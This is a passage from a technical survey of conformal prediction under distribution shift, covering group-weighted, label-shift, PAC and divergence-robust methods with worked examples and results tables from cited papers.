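Coverage is at least 1 − α minus the largest value of q_k/n_k. With 20 equally common groups and 50 calibration examples in each, the coverage loss is at most 0.05/50, or 0.1 percentage points. If one instead estimated the group weights from a separate sample of 1,000, Lei and Candès's bound would allow a loss of about 5.5 points.

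The guarantee is much tighter because the weights come from the same examples as the scores. If a group is overrepresented in the calibration set by chance, each of its members gets a lower weight, so the group's total weight is always q_k. The only remaining error comes from the new case. A new case from group k is exchangeable with the calibration examples in that group, and swapping it with one of them moves only q_k/n_k of the total weight.

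One very small group can determine how much coverage is lost, even when all the other groups are large. In a simulation, one group had a single calibration example and the rest had 100 each. With few groups, coverage fell almost as far below the 80% target as when every group had only one example, but the shortfall disappeared as the number of groups grew. The simulation placed the small group's scores at the threshold to produce the worst case, so the loss will usually be smaller in practice.

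If the target shares are unknown, one can estimate them from the group labels of a sample of target cases. Using 999 cases lowers the guaranteed coverage by only another 0.1 percentage points.

### Abstaining where overlap is poor

Without known groups, one can decline to make predictions for inputs that the source barely represents. Laghuvarapu and colleagues do this with a selective version of kernel mean matching:

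1. Give each target input a selection value between 0 and 1, with an average of at least 0.5.
2. Choose these values together with the calibration weights, so that the weighted calibration inputs match the selected target inputs as closely as possible.
3. Discard target inputs with a selection value below 0.2.
4. Run ordinary kernel mean matching on the remaining inputs, and make predictions only for those.

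They tested the method on five drug-discovery datasets, where the task was to predict properties such as toxicity. The target set was the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each dataset. The table gives coverage when the intended level was 90%, averaged over five training runs, and the share of target molecules that the selective method kept.

| Dataset | Unweighted | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version | Molecules kept |
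|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 69.8% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 71% |
| Tox21 | 58.6% | 93.1% | 84.7% | 89.2% | 58% |
| BBB-Martins | 43.9% | 46.7% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 60% |
| hERG | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 77% |
| HIV | 68.4% | 99.7% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 62% |

Averaged over a range of coverage targets, the selective version's coverage was closest to the target on all five datasets. However, its coverage was measured only on the molecules it kept, while the other methods were evaluated on all of them. Scoring every method on the same molecules would show how much of the improvement comes from better weights and how much from discarding difficult molecules. On BBB-Martins, which measures whether a molecule enters the brain, the selective version discarded 40% of the molecules and its coverage was still more than 20 points below the target.

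With classifier weights, the prediction sets covered 99.7% of the HIV molecules at every target from 50% to 95%, probably because a few calibration examples with extreme weights determined the threshold regardless of the target.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues also bound the coverage error by the sum of two terms, one for the remaining mismatch and one for the effective sample size. At 95% confidence, the second term is 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, which must be about 15,500 to bring the term down to 5 percentage points. Their largest calibration set had 6,169 molecules. The bound explains why good matching and even weights help, but it is too loose to certify these results.

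### Inputs that the source never shows

If part of the target lies where the source has zero probability, no finite weight can represent it. We cannot tell from a sample whether this is the case or the weight is just very large. Suppose 10% of the target falls in a region that contains none of 1,000 source inputs. At 95% confidence, the region's source probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, and at 0.3% the average weight there would be about 33. Whatever the probability is, there are no labels from the region to calibrate on.

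One safe option is to return every possible answer for inputs that the source distribution doesn't cover, as weighted conformal prediction does for patients who could never receive a treatment. But the user has to know which inputs those are, and an estimated ratio may give an ordinary finite weight to an input far from any source example.

If the unsupported part of the target is smaller than α, one can instead accept that the sets may miss all of it and require higher coverage on the rest. With 4% of the target unsupported and α = 0.1, the remaining 96% needs coverage of 90/96, or 93.75%. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* does this automatically by assigning infinite scores to groups with no calibration examples. If these groups make up more than 10% of the target, the threshold becomes infinite for every group. Capping the weights has a similar effect. In the 4% example, if the weights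 were estimated well, the mean capped weight would be at most 0.96, so the coverage target would rise by at least 4 percentage points.

Another option is to estimate weights on a summary of the inputs, such as the hidden layer of a neural network, where the source and target populations may overlap. Wang and Goel did this with data on violent crime in 1,994 US communities. For each racial group they considered, they assigned communities below the group's median percentage to the source and the rest to the target, so the two did not overlap on that variable. For the splits by Hispanic and Asian population, capped weights gave coverage close to the 80% target with little variation. For the split by Black population, coverage fell far short for every method except uncapped weights and weights with a high cap.

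Wang and Goel suspect that their class of functions could not represent the density ratio in that case. Another possibility is that communities with the same hidden-layer values had different crime rates on the two sides of the split. The covariate-shift assumption would then fail for those values.

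## When the mix of labels changes

Weights computed from the inputs also fail when a disease becomes more common. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier that is trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease and then, in January, predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. A cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak, so the covariate-shift assumption is false. But pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, which makes this a case of label shift. Under label shift, an example's importance weight depends only on its label y. The weight is w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the label's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source.

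For classification, label shift is a much easier problem than covariate shift. With K classes, the unknowns are K numbers rather than a function of the inputs, which may have thousands of dimensions. Unlabelled target cases are usually enough to identify these numbers.

### Estimating the weights from the confusion matrix

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative cases in the source. These rates are the same in the target, because the classifier's output depends only on the input and the distribution of inputs within each class doesn't change. If a share π of the target is positive, the classifier flags 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) of target cases. If it flags 55% of them, then π = 0.5. If 20% of the source was positive, the weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for positives and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for negatives.

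For K classes, let Cᵢⱼ be the probability that a source case belongs to class j and the classifier predicts class i, and let μᵢ be the share of target cases for which it predicts class i. C is called the confusion matrix. The same reasoning gives μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ. In the example, the equations are

0.18 · w₊ + 0.16 · w₋ = 0.55

0.02 · w₊ + 0.64 · w₋ = 0.45.

Lipton and colleagues call this method black box shift estimation. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as C is invertible and every class in the target also occurs in the source. They prove that the squared error of the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the sample size and grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of C, a measure of how far C is from being non-invertible.

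*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) distinguishes "hard" confusion matrices, which count predicted classes, from "soft" ones, which average the predicted probabilities. It also covers a maximum-likelihood method that treats the classifier's probabilities as the true ones.

### A threshold for each candidate label

Label shift reduces coverage when the cases that the prediction sets miss most often become more common, as in the two-hospital example. If the classes were almost perfectly separable, coverage would barely change.

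*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adapts weighted conformal prediction to label shift. Each calibration example gets the weight of its label. The new case also needs a weight, but its label is unknown, so the method tries each candidate label y. It computes the weighted quantile as if the new case had weight w(y), and includes y in the prediction set if the score for y is at or below that quantile.

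Suppose a calibration set has 100 examples, 20 of them positive, and α = 0.1. The calibration weights add up to 100. The three highest scores belong to positives and the next seven to negatives.

| Candidate label | Total weight | Weight needed (90%) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, either label | 101 | 90.9 | 10th highest score |
| Negative | 100.625 | 90.56 | 7th highest score |
| Positive | 102.5 | 92.25 | 4th highest score |

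With the true weights, coverage in the target is at least 1 − α for any calibration size. With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this only in the limit, as the amount of data used to estimate the weights grows. They also assume that the cumulative weight never equals exactly 1 − α at one of the scores, because if it did, a tiny error in the weights could move the threshold to the next score.

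They tested the method on white wines with three quality ratings, changing the class proportions from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Unweighted sets fell short of the intended coverage, the true weights brought coverage close to it, and estimated weights did slightly worse than the true ones. They had only about 100 wines for calibration, and weights of 4, 1.25 and 0.2 reduce the effective sample size to about 45, so coverage would vary considerably between calibration sets even with the true weights. In a simulation with three overlapping classes, repeated 1,000 times, both true and estimated weights restored coverage.

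Label shift's advantage over covariate shift is smaller when the answer is a number, because the weight is then a function of the answer instead of a short list. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) found that estimated weights still recovered the lost coverage on molecular data. In *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also worked with molecules and found that every method lost some coverage under stronger shifts, which they attribute to estimating the weights from predicted labels.

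### Correcting the probabilities themselves

With only two classes, a prediction set that contains both gives very little information, and a reliable probability may be more useful. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies. For example, of the patients given a 70% probability of disease, 70% should have it. Label shift also breaks calibration.

Podkopaev and Ramdas group source cases into bins by the classifier's output and record the frequency of each label in each bin. By Bayes' rule, the frequency of label y in the same bin of the target is

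w(y) · (source frequency of y) / Σₖ w(k) · (source frequency of k).

With a weight of 2.5 for positives and 0.625 for negatives, a bin that is half positive in the source is 80% positive in the target, since 1.25/(1.25 + 0.3125) = 0.8.

The correction can magnify errors in the source frequencies. Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the total error in a bin's target frequencies by 2κ times the source error, plus a term for errors in the weights, where κ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. Here κ is 4, so the first term is eight times the source error. The actual effect is smaller. In the bin above, a source error of 1 percentage point changes the corrected probability by about 0.6 points, although in bins with very few positives the factor approaches 4.

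In an experiment with ten bins, wines were classified as good or not, and the class proportions were changed from 80:20 to 50:50, which gives the same two weights. Only the corrected probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. Estimated weights worked nearly as well as the true ones.

### Calibrating each class separately

Label shift leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged. Calibrating a separate threshold for each class on that class's source examples therefore gives coverage of at least 1 − α for every class, and so for any mixture of classes. This label-conditional method needs no weights or target data, and its guarantee is exact for finite samples.

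Calibrating each class separately requires at least nine examples of every class to get a finite threshold at α = 0.1. If a class makes up 10% of the source and the calibration set has 100 examples, that class will have fewer than nine about a third of the time.

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the two approaches in a three-class simulation where the rarest class made up 10% of the source. Under shift, label-conditional sets were about as large as weighted sets built with the true weights when there were about 350 calibration examples, and larger when there were about 100. They were also larger when there was no shift, because they guarantee coverage for each label, not just on average.

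*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests the method in simulations of pure label shift with 10 and 60 classes. Coverage was 90.0–90.2% on average and 88.7–89.2% in the worst class. A weighted method designed for covariate shift had coverage of only 80–87% in its worst class. Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can therefore do harm. A single unweighted threshold still had average coverage of 88.7–89.9% in these simulations.

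For many applications, label-conditional calibration seems the better default when every class has plenty of examples. Weighting is more attractive when some classes are rare in the source or when only average coverage matters.

### PAC sets with estimated weights

A finite-sample guarantee with estimated weights has to allow for their error. Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, do this in three steps:

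1. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each of the K² entries of C and each of the K entries of μ.
2. Solve μ = Cw by Gaussian elimination, the usual method for linear equations, but with intervals in place of numbers. At every step, the lower limit of a result uses the ends of the intervals that make it smallest, and the upper limit those that make it largest.
3. Use the resulting intervals for the weights in Park and colleagues' rejection sampling method, which protects against the worst weights within them.

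The method divides δ equally among the K(K + 1) intervals and the final step. With two classes this makes 7 parts, and with 13 classes it makes 183.

Suppose each number in the two equations above could be off by 0.01 in either direction. Eliminating w₊ from the second equation leaves a coefficient of 0.60 to 0.64 for w₋ and a right-hand side of 0.34 to 0.43. This puts w₋ between 0.53 and 0.72, and substituting back puts w₊ between 2.20 and 2.83. For δ = 0.05, estimating the numbers to within 0.01 takes about 18,000 labelled source cases and as many unlabelled target cases.

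Unlike Park and colleagues' intervals for covariate shift, these intervals do not require an assumption about how smoothly the densities vary. But interval elimination is conservative because it assumes the errors at every step could all be at their worst at once. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) replaces the inversion with constraints on the weights and proves that the resulting confidence region is tighter. It uses this region to build PAC sets and conformal sets with finite-sample coverage.

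Si and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of five datasets, with δ = 0.0005. For datasets where they tested two shifts, the table shows the larger one.

| Dataset | Classes | Share of the class that grew most | Its weight | Allowed error α | Source / target cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC Heart (health survey) | 2 | 6% → 36.4% | 6.1 | 0.1 | 42,000 / 42,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10 | 10% → 40% | 4.0 | 0.1 | 27,000 / 19,997 |
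| AG News (articles) | 4 | 7.7% → 62.5% | 8.1 | 0.05 | 26,000 / 12,800 |
| Entity-13 (images) | 13 | 7.7% → 43.7% | 5.7 | 0.1 | 52,000 / 21,000 |
| ChestX-ray | 6 | 4.5% → 44.5% | 9.9 | 0.3 | 67,200 / 35,200 |

Their method met the PAC guarantee in every experiment. The only baseline that consistently met it was calibrating on the source for miscoverage α/B, but that baseline's sets were larger on average in all five settings in the table. Rejection sampling that treated the estimated weights as exact did not meet the guarantee on the heart data and Entity-13, so allowing for uncertainty in the weights matters even with tens of thousands of examples.

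The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10 when one class's share grew only from 10% to 18.2%. Dividing α by B enlarges the prediction sets only slightly when B is below 2, while the weight intervals are wide even if the shift is small. On the heart data with a small shift, separate PAC thresholds for each class roughly met the error limit but gave larger sets.

Si and colleagues created all these shifts by resampling labelled data, so the label-shift assumption held by construction.

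### When the classifier cannot tell classes apart

Suppose instead that the classifier flags 60% of positives and 50% of negatives. It still flags 55% of a target that is half positive, but a change of 1 percentage point in the flagged share now changes the estimate of π by 10 points. With 1,000 target cases, the standard error of the estimate is about 16 points, compared with 2 points for the original classifier. If the classifier flags fewer than half of the cases, the estimate is negative.

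The PAC method fails more visibly. With the same uncertainty of 0.01 in each number, a lower limit becomes negative during elimination and the basic algorithm stops. Replacing negative limits with zero lets it continue, but the resulting weight intervals are 0 to 3.1 for negatives and 0 to 5.1 for positives. These intervals rule out no possible weights, because negatives make up 80% of the source and cannot have a weight above 1.25, while positives make up 20% and cannot have a weight above 5.

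Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes, or merging the classes that the classifier confuses. Merging loses the separate frequency estimates for those classes but can save the estimates for the others. When they retrain a classifier with the weights, they replace negative weights with zero and make no correction if σ is too small. Without a correction, prediction sets would still lose coverage because of the shift.

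### When a class changes its appearance

A more serious failure occurs when positives in the target look different from positives in the source. Suppose 70% of target cases are positive but the original classifier now recognises only 70% of them. It flags 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 55% of cases, as before, so the estimated weight for positives is still 2.5, although the true ratio of frequencies is 3.5. More data would only narrow the PAC intervals around the wrong value. Even the correct ratio might not restore coverage, because the source scores no longer represent the positives in the target.

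Label-conditional calibration depends on the same assumption. Han and colleagues calibrated on NTU RGB+D 60, a dataset of people performing everyday actions, and tested on five of the same actions recorded with a different sensor. Class thresholds intended to give 90% coverage gave 49%, and coverage in the worst class was almost zero. On CIFAR-100 images with added noise, they raised coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 56% to 71%, but overall coverage was only 82%. Han and colleagues also prove that, if the shift is unrestricted, even unlimited unlabelled target data cannot determine the right class thresholds.

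As a partial check of the label shift assumption, Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the source inputs by the estimated weights and comparing them with the target inputs. The comparison has to use more detail than the predicted classes, because the weights were chosen to make their frequencies match. A clear mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a good match does not prove it, since the same inputs could have different labels in the target data.

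*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which class frequencies stay fixed and only the inputs within each class change. Its method calibrates on target inputs, using predicted labels in place of the missing true ones. The proven bound on the loss of coverage depends on the classifier's loss on source data and on how far the inputs of each class have moved. Without target labels, a user cannot measure that distance directly and has to assume a limit on it.

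## Protection against every shift up to a given size

Assuming covariate shift or label shift rules out most of the ways data can change, and estimating the weights requires a sample from the target. Cauchois and colleagues need neither these assumptions nor the sample. They set a limit on how far the target may be from the source and raise the threshold until coverage is at least 1 − α for every distribution within that limit.

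### Measuring the size of a shift

The limit applies to an f-divergence. Let w = dQ/dP be the weight of a whole example, input and answer together, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence of the target from the source is

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)].

Without a shift, every weight is 1 and the divergence is zero. The function f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence is half the variance of the weights, so a value of 0.05 means the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.32.

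The distributions whose divergence from the source is at most ρ form a ball of radius ρ around it. The ball contains all small enough covariate shifts, label shifts and changes in the relation between inputs and answers. For both of these divergences, it excludes any target that gives positive probability to something impossible in the source.

### Why the worst case is a higher quantile

Suppose a threshold has coverage β in the source and z in some target within the ball. The average weight is then z/β among the examples that the prediction sets cover and (1 − z)/(1 − β) among those they miss. If we replace every weight by the average for its group, the coverage z stays the same, and the divergence cannot increase because f is convex. Coverage z is therefore possible within the ball exactly when

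β · f(z/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

Let g(β) be the smallest z that satisfies this. It depends on f, ρ and β, but not on the data distribution or the number of input variables. Choosing β so that g(β) = 1 − α and using the ordinary β-quantile of the source scores gives coverage of at least 1 − α throughout the ball.

For the chi-squared divergence, the left side simplifies to (β − z)²/(2β(1 − β)), so

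g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0.05 and a 90% target, setting g(β) = 0.9 gives 1.1β² − 1.9β + 0.81 = 0, whose larger root is 0.961. One therefore uses the 96.1% quantile. In the worst target, the missed examples are 2.6 times as common as in the source, which raises miscoverage from 3.9% to 10%.

Cauchois and colleagues give this formula for g alongside f(t) = (t − 1)², without the factor ½. For that f, the formula should have no 2 under the square root, and a radius of 0.05 requires only the 94.9% quantile. Anyone who uses a published radius should check which definition of f it uses.

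| Chi-squared radius | Worst coverage of the ordinary 90% threshold | Quantile needed for 90% | Calibration examples needed for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.8% | 93.5% | 15 |
| 0.05 | 80.5% | 96.1% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 71.0% | 98.3% | 57 |
| 1 | 47.6% | 99.5% | 218 |

### The guarantee for a finite sample

In the theorem, the threshold is the k-th smallest score among m independent calibration examples, where k is mβ rounded up. If the true divergence is ρ*, coverage is at least g*(k/(m + 1)), where g* is the function g with radius ρ* in place of ρ. This bound can fall slightly below 1 − α even when ρ* is within the chosen radius. Setting k to β(m + 1) rounded up removes the shortfall. With 1,000 examples and a radius of 0.05, the threshold is then the 963rd smallest score, compared with the 901st for ordinary conformal prediction.

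If the shift is larger than expected, the guarantee weakens gradually. In this example, coverage is at least 87.7% when the true divergence is twice the radius, and at least 84.1% when it is four times the radius. If there is no shift, coverage is about 96% and the sets are larger than they need to be.

The guarantee is marginal, but the same function g gives a PAC version, which applies the Clopper–Pearson construction to the source with a miscoverage limit of 3.9% instead of 10%. For δ = 0.05, this raises the minimum number of calibration examples from 29 to 76.

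### Choosing a radius from the source data

To choose ρ, Cauchois and colleagues look for variation that is already present in the source. Rare kinds of input tend to have high scores, and future data might consist mainly of one such kind. Their main procedure works as follows:

1. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs.
2. For each direction, consider every slab, meaning all inputs whose position along that direction lies between two limits, that contains at least a given share of the calibration data, such as a third.
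3. Find the lowest threshold that gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every such slab, for most of the directions (95% in their simulations).
4. Take the largest ρ whose worst-case threshold does not exceed this one.

A faster version regresses the scores on the inputs, using part of the data, to find a direction in which the scores tend to rise. It then searches only the slabs along that direction.

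The paper proves that the main procedure comes close to the intended coverage in the slabs as the sample grows, but still calls the approach heuristic, though well motivated. The source data cannot show how future data will differ, and the regression is guaranteed to find the worst direction only under strong conditions, such as one direction being the worst at every threshold.

The minimum slab size also limits the radius. A slab with a third of the data can have at most three times the overall miss rate. With α = 0.1, the procedure therefore never needs to push source miscoverage below 3.3%, which corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.069. If slabs may contain as little as a tenth of the data, the limit on the radius rises to 0.41. Choosing the minimum slab size instead of the radius still requires a judgement about future shifts, though perhaps one that is easier to think about.

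### The new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

Cauchois and colleagues ran their main test on real shifts with the versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rebuilt by Recht and co-authors. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 70% of each original dataset, calibrated on the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits. Standard conformal sets had average coverage of 88% instead of 95% on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, and 80% instead of 90% on 10,000 new ImageNet images.

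The robust sets had higher coverage than the standard sets on both datasets, whether the radius came from random directions, regression or a classifier trained to separate high scores from low ones. According to the paper, they were not substantially larger. This is encouraging because the new images were unlikely to differ from the old ones in the way the slab assumption requires. But two image benchmarks, rebuilt to resemble the originals, are limited evidence that the procedure will produce a large enough radius on other data.

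We can also invert the formula for g to find the smallest shift that could have caused these losses. The chi-squared divergence must have been at least 0.052 for CIFAR-10 and 0.056 for ImageNet. The actual divergences may have been far larger, because real shifts rarely affect only the examples that the sets miss.

For the same reason, a radius smaller than the true shift often suffices. When Cauchois and colleagues used a radius of 0.01 on the artificially tilted regression datasets described earlier, average coverage was above 95% on five datasets where standard intervals had fallen short, including the airfoil data, for which they report a divergence of 3.65.

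### Small changes to everything, large changes to a few

A new camera might make every photograph slightly darker than any in the source data. The chi-squared divergence between the two sets of images would then be infinite, although the classifier might hardly be affected. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance that allows for such changes. A target is within the limits ε and ρ if one can pair source examples with target examples so that at most a share ρ of the pairs are more than ε apart.

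If the limits apply to the scores, then in the worst case every score rises by ε and a further share ρ of the scores moves from below the threshold to above it. The threshold that protects against this is the (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the source scores plus ε, with a small correction for the finite sample. When ε is zero, ρ limits the total variation distance, and with α = 0.10, a ρ of 0.05 requires the 95% quantile. If the score is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, an ε of 0.5 lowers a probability cut-off of 0.20 to about 0.12.

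If ε instead limits changes to the data, one multiplies it by the most the score can change per unit of distance. This factor can be very large for a neural network. Aolaritei and colleagues used a factor of 2 in their experiments because a factor estimated from the data gave a rather loose bound, and they found 2 sufficient in practice.

The first experiments added noise to images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and from ImageNet, and changed 1% to 5% of the labels. The coverage of standard sets fell further below 90% as these changes grew, while the Lévy–Prokhorov and chi-squared methods both stayed valid. The Lévy–Prokhorov sets were about the same size as the chi-squared sets on ImageNet and much smaller on MNIST. The experimenters knew the noise level and the share of changed labels because they had created the shift themselves. They did not know the size of the shift in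 the iWildCam wildlife photographs, so they tried a grid of values for the two limits, ε and ρ. The best combinations gave 90% coverage with about 7 of the 182 species per set, but finding them required the target labels. The paper leaves estimating ε and ρ to future work.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) gives both the f-divergence and the Lévy–Prokhorov thresholds and uses them to keep plans safe when the environment changes, so the approach is already spreading beyond classification benchmarks.

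### Wasserstein distance between scores

The Wasserstein distance W between two score distributions is the average distance that scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the area between their cumulative distribution functions. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use it to bound the difference between source and target coverage by

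√(2LW),

where L is the highest density of the source scores. The reason is geometric. If the two functions differ by h at the threshold, the source function can close this gap no faster than its maximum slope L, so the area between them is at least that of a triangle with height h and base h/L. Hence W is at least h²/(2L).

The bound can be loose. If source scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and every score rises by 0.005, coverage changes by half a percentage point, but the bound allows a change of 10 points.

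Xu and colleagues split the distance into a part due to the inputs, which importance weights can remove, and a part due to the relation between inputs and answers. They reduce the second part by adding a penalty to the model's training loss, so their method changes the model as well as the threshold. The method assumes the target is an unknown mixture of several training populations.

On six datasets, including traffic speeds and the spread of epidemics, coverage differed from its target by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The prediction sets were 37% smaller than those of a method that protects against the worst mixture, but that method kept its coverage guarantee. The Wasserstein distance tracked coverage errors more closely than total variation distance on five of the six datasets. This comparison averaged the errors over coverage targets from 10% to 90%, which favours a distance that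 adds up differences at all thresholds, so a user interested only in 90% coverage might see less benefit.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* that similar overall score distributions do not ensure good coverage at each input. They instead train an invertible network that maps target inputs and answers to the source distribution, construct a prediction set there and map that set back.

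### Reweighting the inputs and guarding against the rest

When target inputs are available, one can estimate how the inputs have changed, but protecting against the worst case for a whole example ignores this information. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, reweight the calibration scores for the change in inputs, as in weighted conformal prediction, and then take the weighted quantile at the raised level β instead of 1 − α. The radius ρ now limits only the change in the distribution of the answer at each input. With the true weights, coverage is at least 1 − α if this change stays within ρ at almost every input.

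One of their simulations shows how much separating the two shifts can help. The inputs had 50 dimensions, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.64 for the inputs and 0.01 for the answers given the inputs. For a 90% target, a radius of 0.01 requires the 93.7% quantile. Treating the shift as a whole requires a radius of 0.65 and the 99.994% quantile, which is finite only with more than 17,000 calibration examples. The simulation had 1,000, and as expected, the method of Cauchois and colleagues often returned infinite intervals in these tests.

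Ai and Ren found the same pattern on three real or partly real datasets, with a coverage target of 80%. One experiment used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with New York as the source and South Dakota as the target. On all three datasets, standard and weighted conformal prediction covered less than 80%, and protection against the worst joint shift was far too conservative. The combined method stayed close to 80% for a wide range of radii.

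The combined method still depends on the estimated weights, and the raised quantile magnifies their errors. With a chi-squared radius of 0.05, the bound on the loss of coverage is about 1.75 times Lei and Candès's bound for the same weights. Ai and Ren also give a doubly robust version, in which the loss depends on the product of two estimation errors.

The method also applies to the effect of a treatment on an individual when an unrecorded factor influences both who is treated and the outcome. Weights based on the recorded data correct for the recorded differences, and the radius limits the average influence of the unrecorded factor.

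### Calibrating on predicted labels

For calibration on target inputs with predicted labels, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* proves that coverage is at least

1 − α − (source loss) − L · d.

The loss depends on the classifier's margin, which is the true class's output minus the highest output among the other classes. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, falls steadily to 0 as the margin grows from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 for larger margins. L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change as the input moves, and d is the average distance that inputs of each class have moved, measured by Wasserstein distance. With α = 0.1, a loss of 0.08, L = 2 and d = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is 72%.

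Predicted labels make the threshold too low, because the predicted label always has the lowest score of any label. With the negative margin as the score, the sets contain at most one label, so their coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. To correct this, the paper replaces the predicted label with a random one when the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a level chosen using labelled source data.

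The table shows coverage on images with added noise and altered appearance. Brackets give the average number of labels per set. The target coverage was 80%.

| Dataset and noise level | Source calibration | Predicted labels | Partly random labels | True target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72% (0.7) | 78% (0.8) | 90% (1.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
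| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 80% (17.1) |

Using predicted labels alone often did worse than ignoring the shift. Using partly random labels did much better, but coverage ranged from 53% to 93%, and a user without target labels could not tell what coverage to expect within that range.

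### Whether the radius can be checked

The main objection to worst-case methods is that the guarantee requires a limit on the shift that nobody can verify without target labels. Unlabeled target inputs can show that the limit is too small, but not that it is large enough. This is because ignoring the labels cannot increase an f-divergence, so the divergence between the two input distributions is only a lower bound on the divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels.

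Between the two hospitals with an unrecorded condition, the chi-squared divergence is 0.074 for the blood tests alone and 0.281 when the condition is included. With a radius of 0.074, the method uses the 96.8% quantile, and coverage at the second hospital is 92%, compared with 82% after weighting by the blood test. At a divergence of 0.281, the theorem guarantees only 83.6% coverage for that quantile. The smaller radius is enough in this example because patients with the condition are only 2.5 times as common at the second hospital, but the hospital could not know this from its inputs.

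Cauchois and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the right level of robustness is perhaps the most glaring open question about their method. They reply that source data often vary enough to suggest a plausible radius, and that coverage degrades gradually if the radius is too small. This seems a good reason to prefer a rough estimate to the radius of zero that standard conformal prediction assumes, although a rough estimate does not guarantee coverage.

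Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper bound on the radius from a small number of target labels, or computing the sets for a range of radii and letting the user choose. The first is of limited use, because with a few hundred target labels one could calibrate on the target directly, which is easier than estimating a divergence. Reporting a range seems more defensible, since it requires no claim about the target. For example, a threshold with 96.1% coverage in the source keeps at least 90% coverage up to a chi-squared divergence of 0.05, and at least 80% up to 0.35. Users can compare these limits with past shifts for which they have labels, such as those seen at earlier hospitals or in earlier years, though the next shift may be larger.

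## Fixed weights for gradual drift

The worst-case methods assume that all calibration examples come from a single source distribution, which is not true under gradual drift. Barber and colleagues handle drift by giving recent examples more weight. They bound the loss of coverage in terms of how much each example's distribution differs from that of the test case.

### The method and its guarantee

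The split version works as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, give each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. For data in time order, one choice is a decay factor ρ raised to the power of the example's age. With ρ = 0.99, the latest example has weight 0.99 and one from 100 steps ago has weight 0.37.
2. Give the test example weight 1, and divide all m + 1 weights by their sum to get normalised weights w̃ᵢ.
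3. Place the test example's weight at infinity and take the weighted 1 − α quantile of the scores as the threshold, as in weighted conformal prediction.

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary conformal prediction, while setting the latest 200 weights to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a sliding window.

Let Z be the calibration examples followed by the test example, let Zⁱ be the same sequence with example i and the test example swapped, and let R(Z) be the list of scores computed from Z. Coverage is at least

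1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)),

where d is total variation distance and the sum runs over the calibration examples. This holds for any joint distribution of the data. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two examples doesn't change the distribution, so every distance is zero and coverage is at least 1 − α for any fixed weights. When there are no ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the same sum plus the test example's normalised weight.

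### Why single swaps are enough

Call a position in a list of scores "strange" if its score is above the weighted 1 − α quantile of the list. In any list, the strange positions carry at most α of the total weight. The proof then has four steps:

1. Draw a random position K, choosing position i with probability w̃ᵢ, and swap the example there with the test example. In the split version this swap happens only in the proof.
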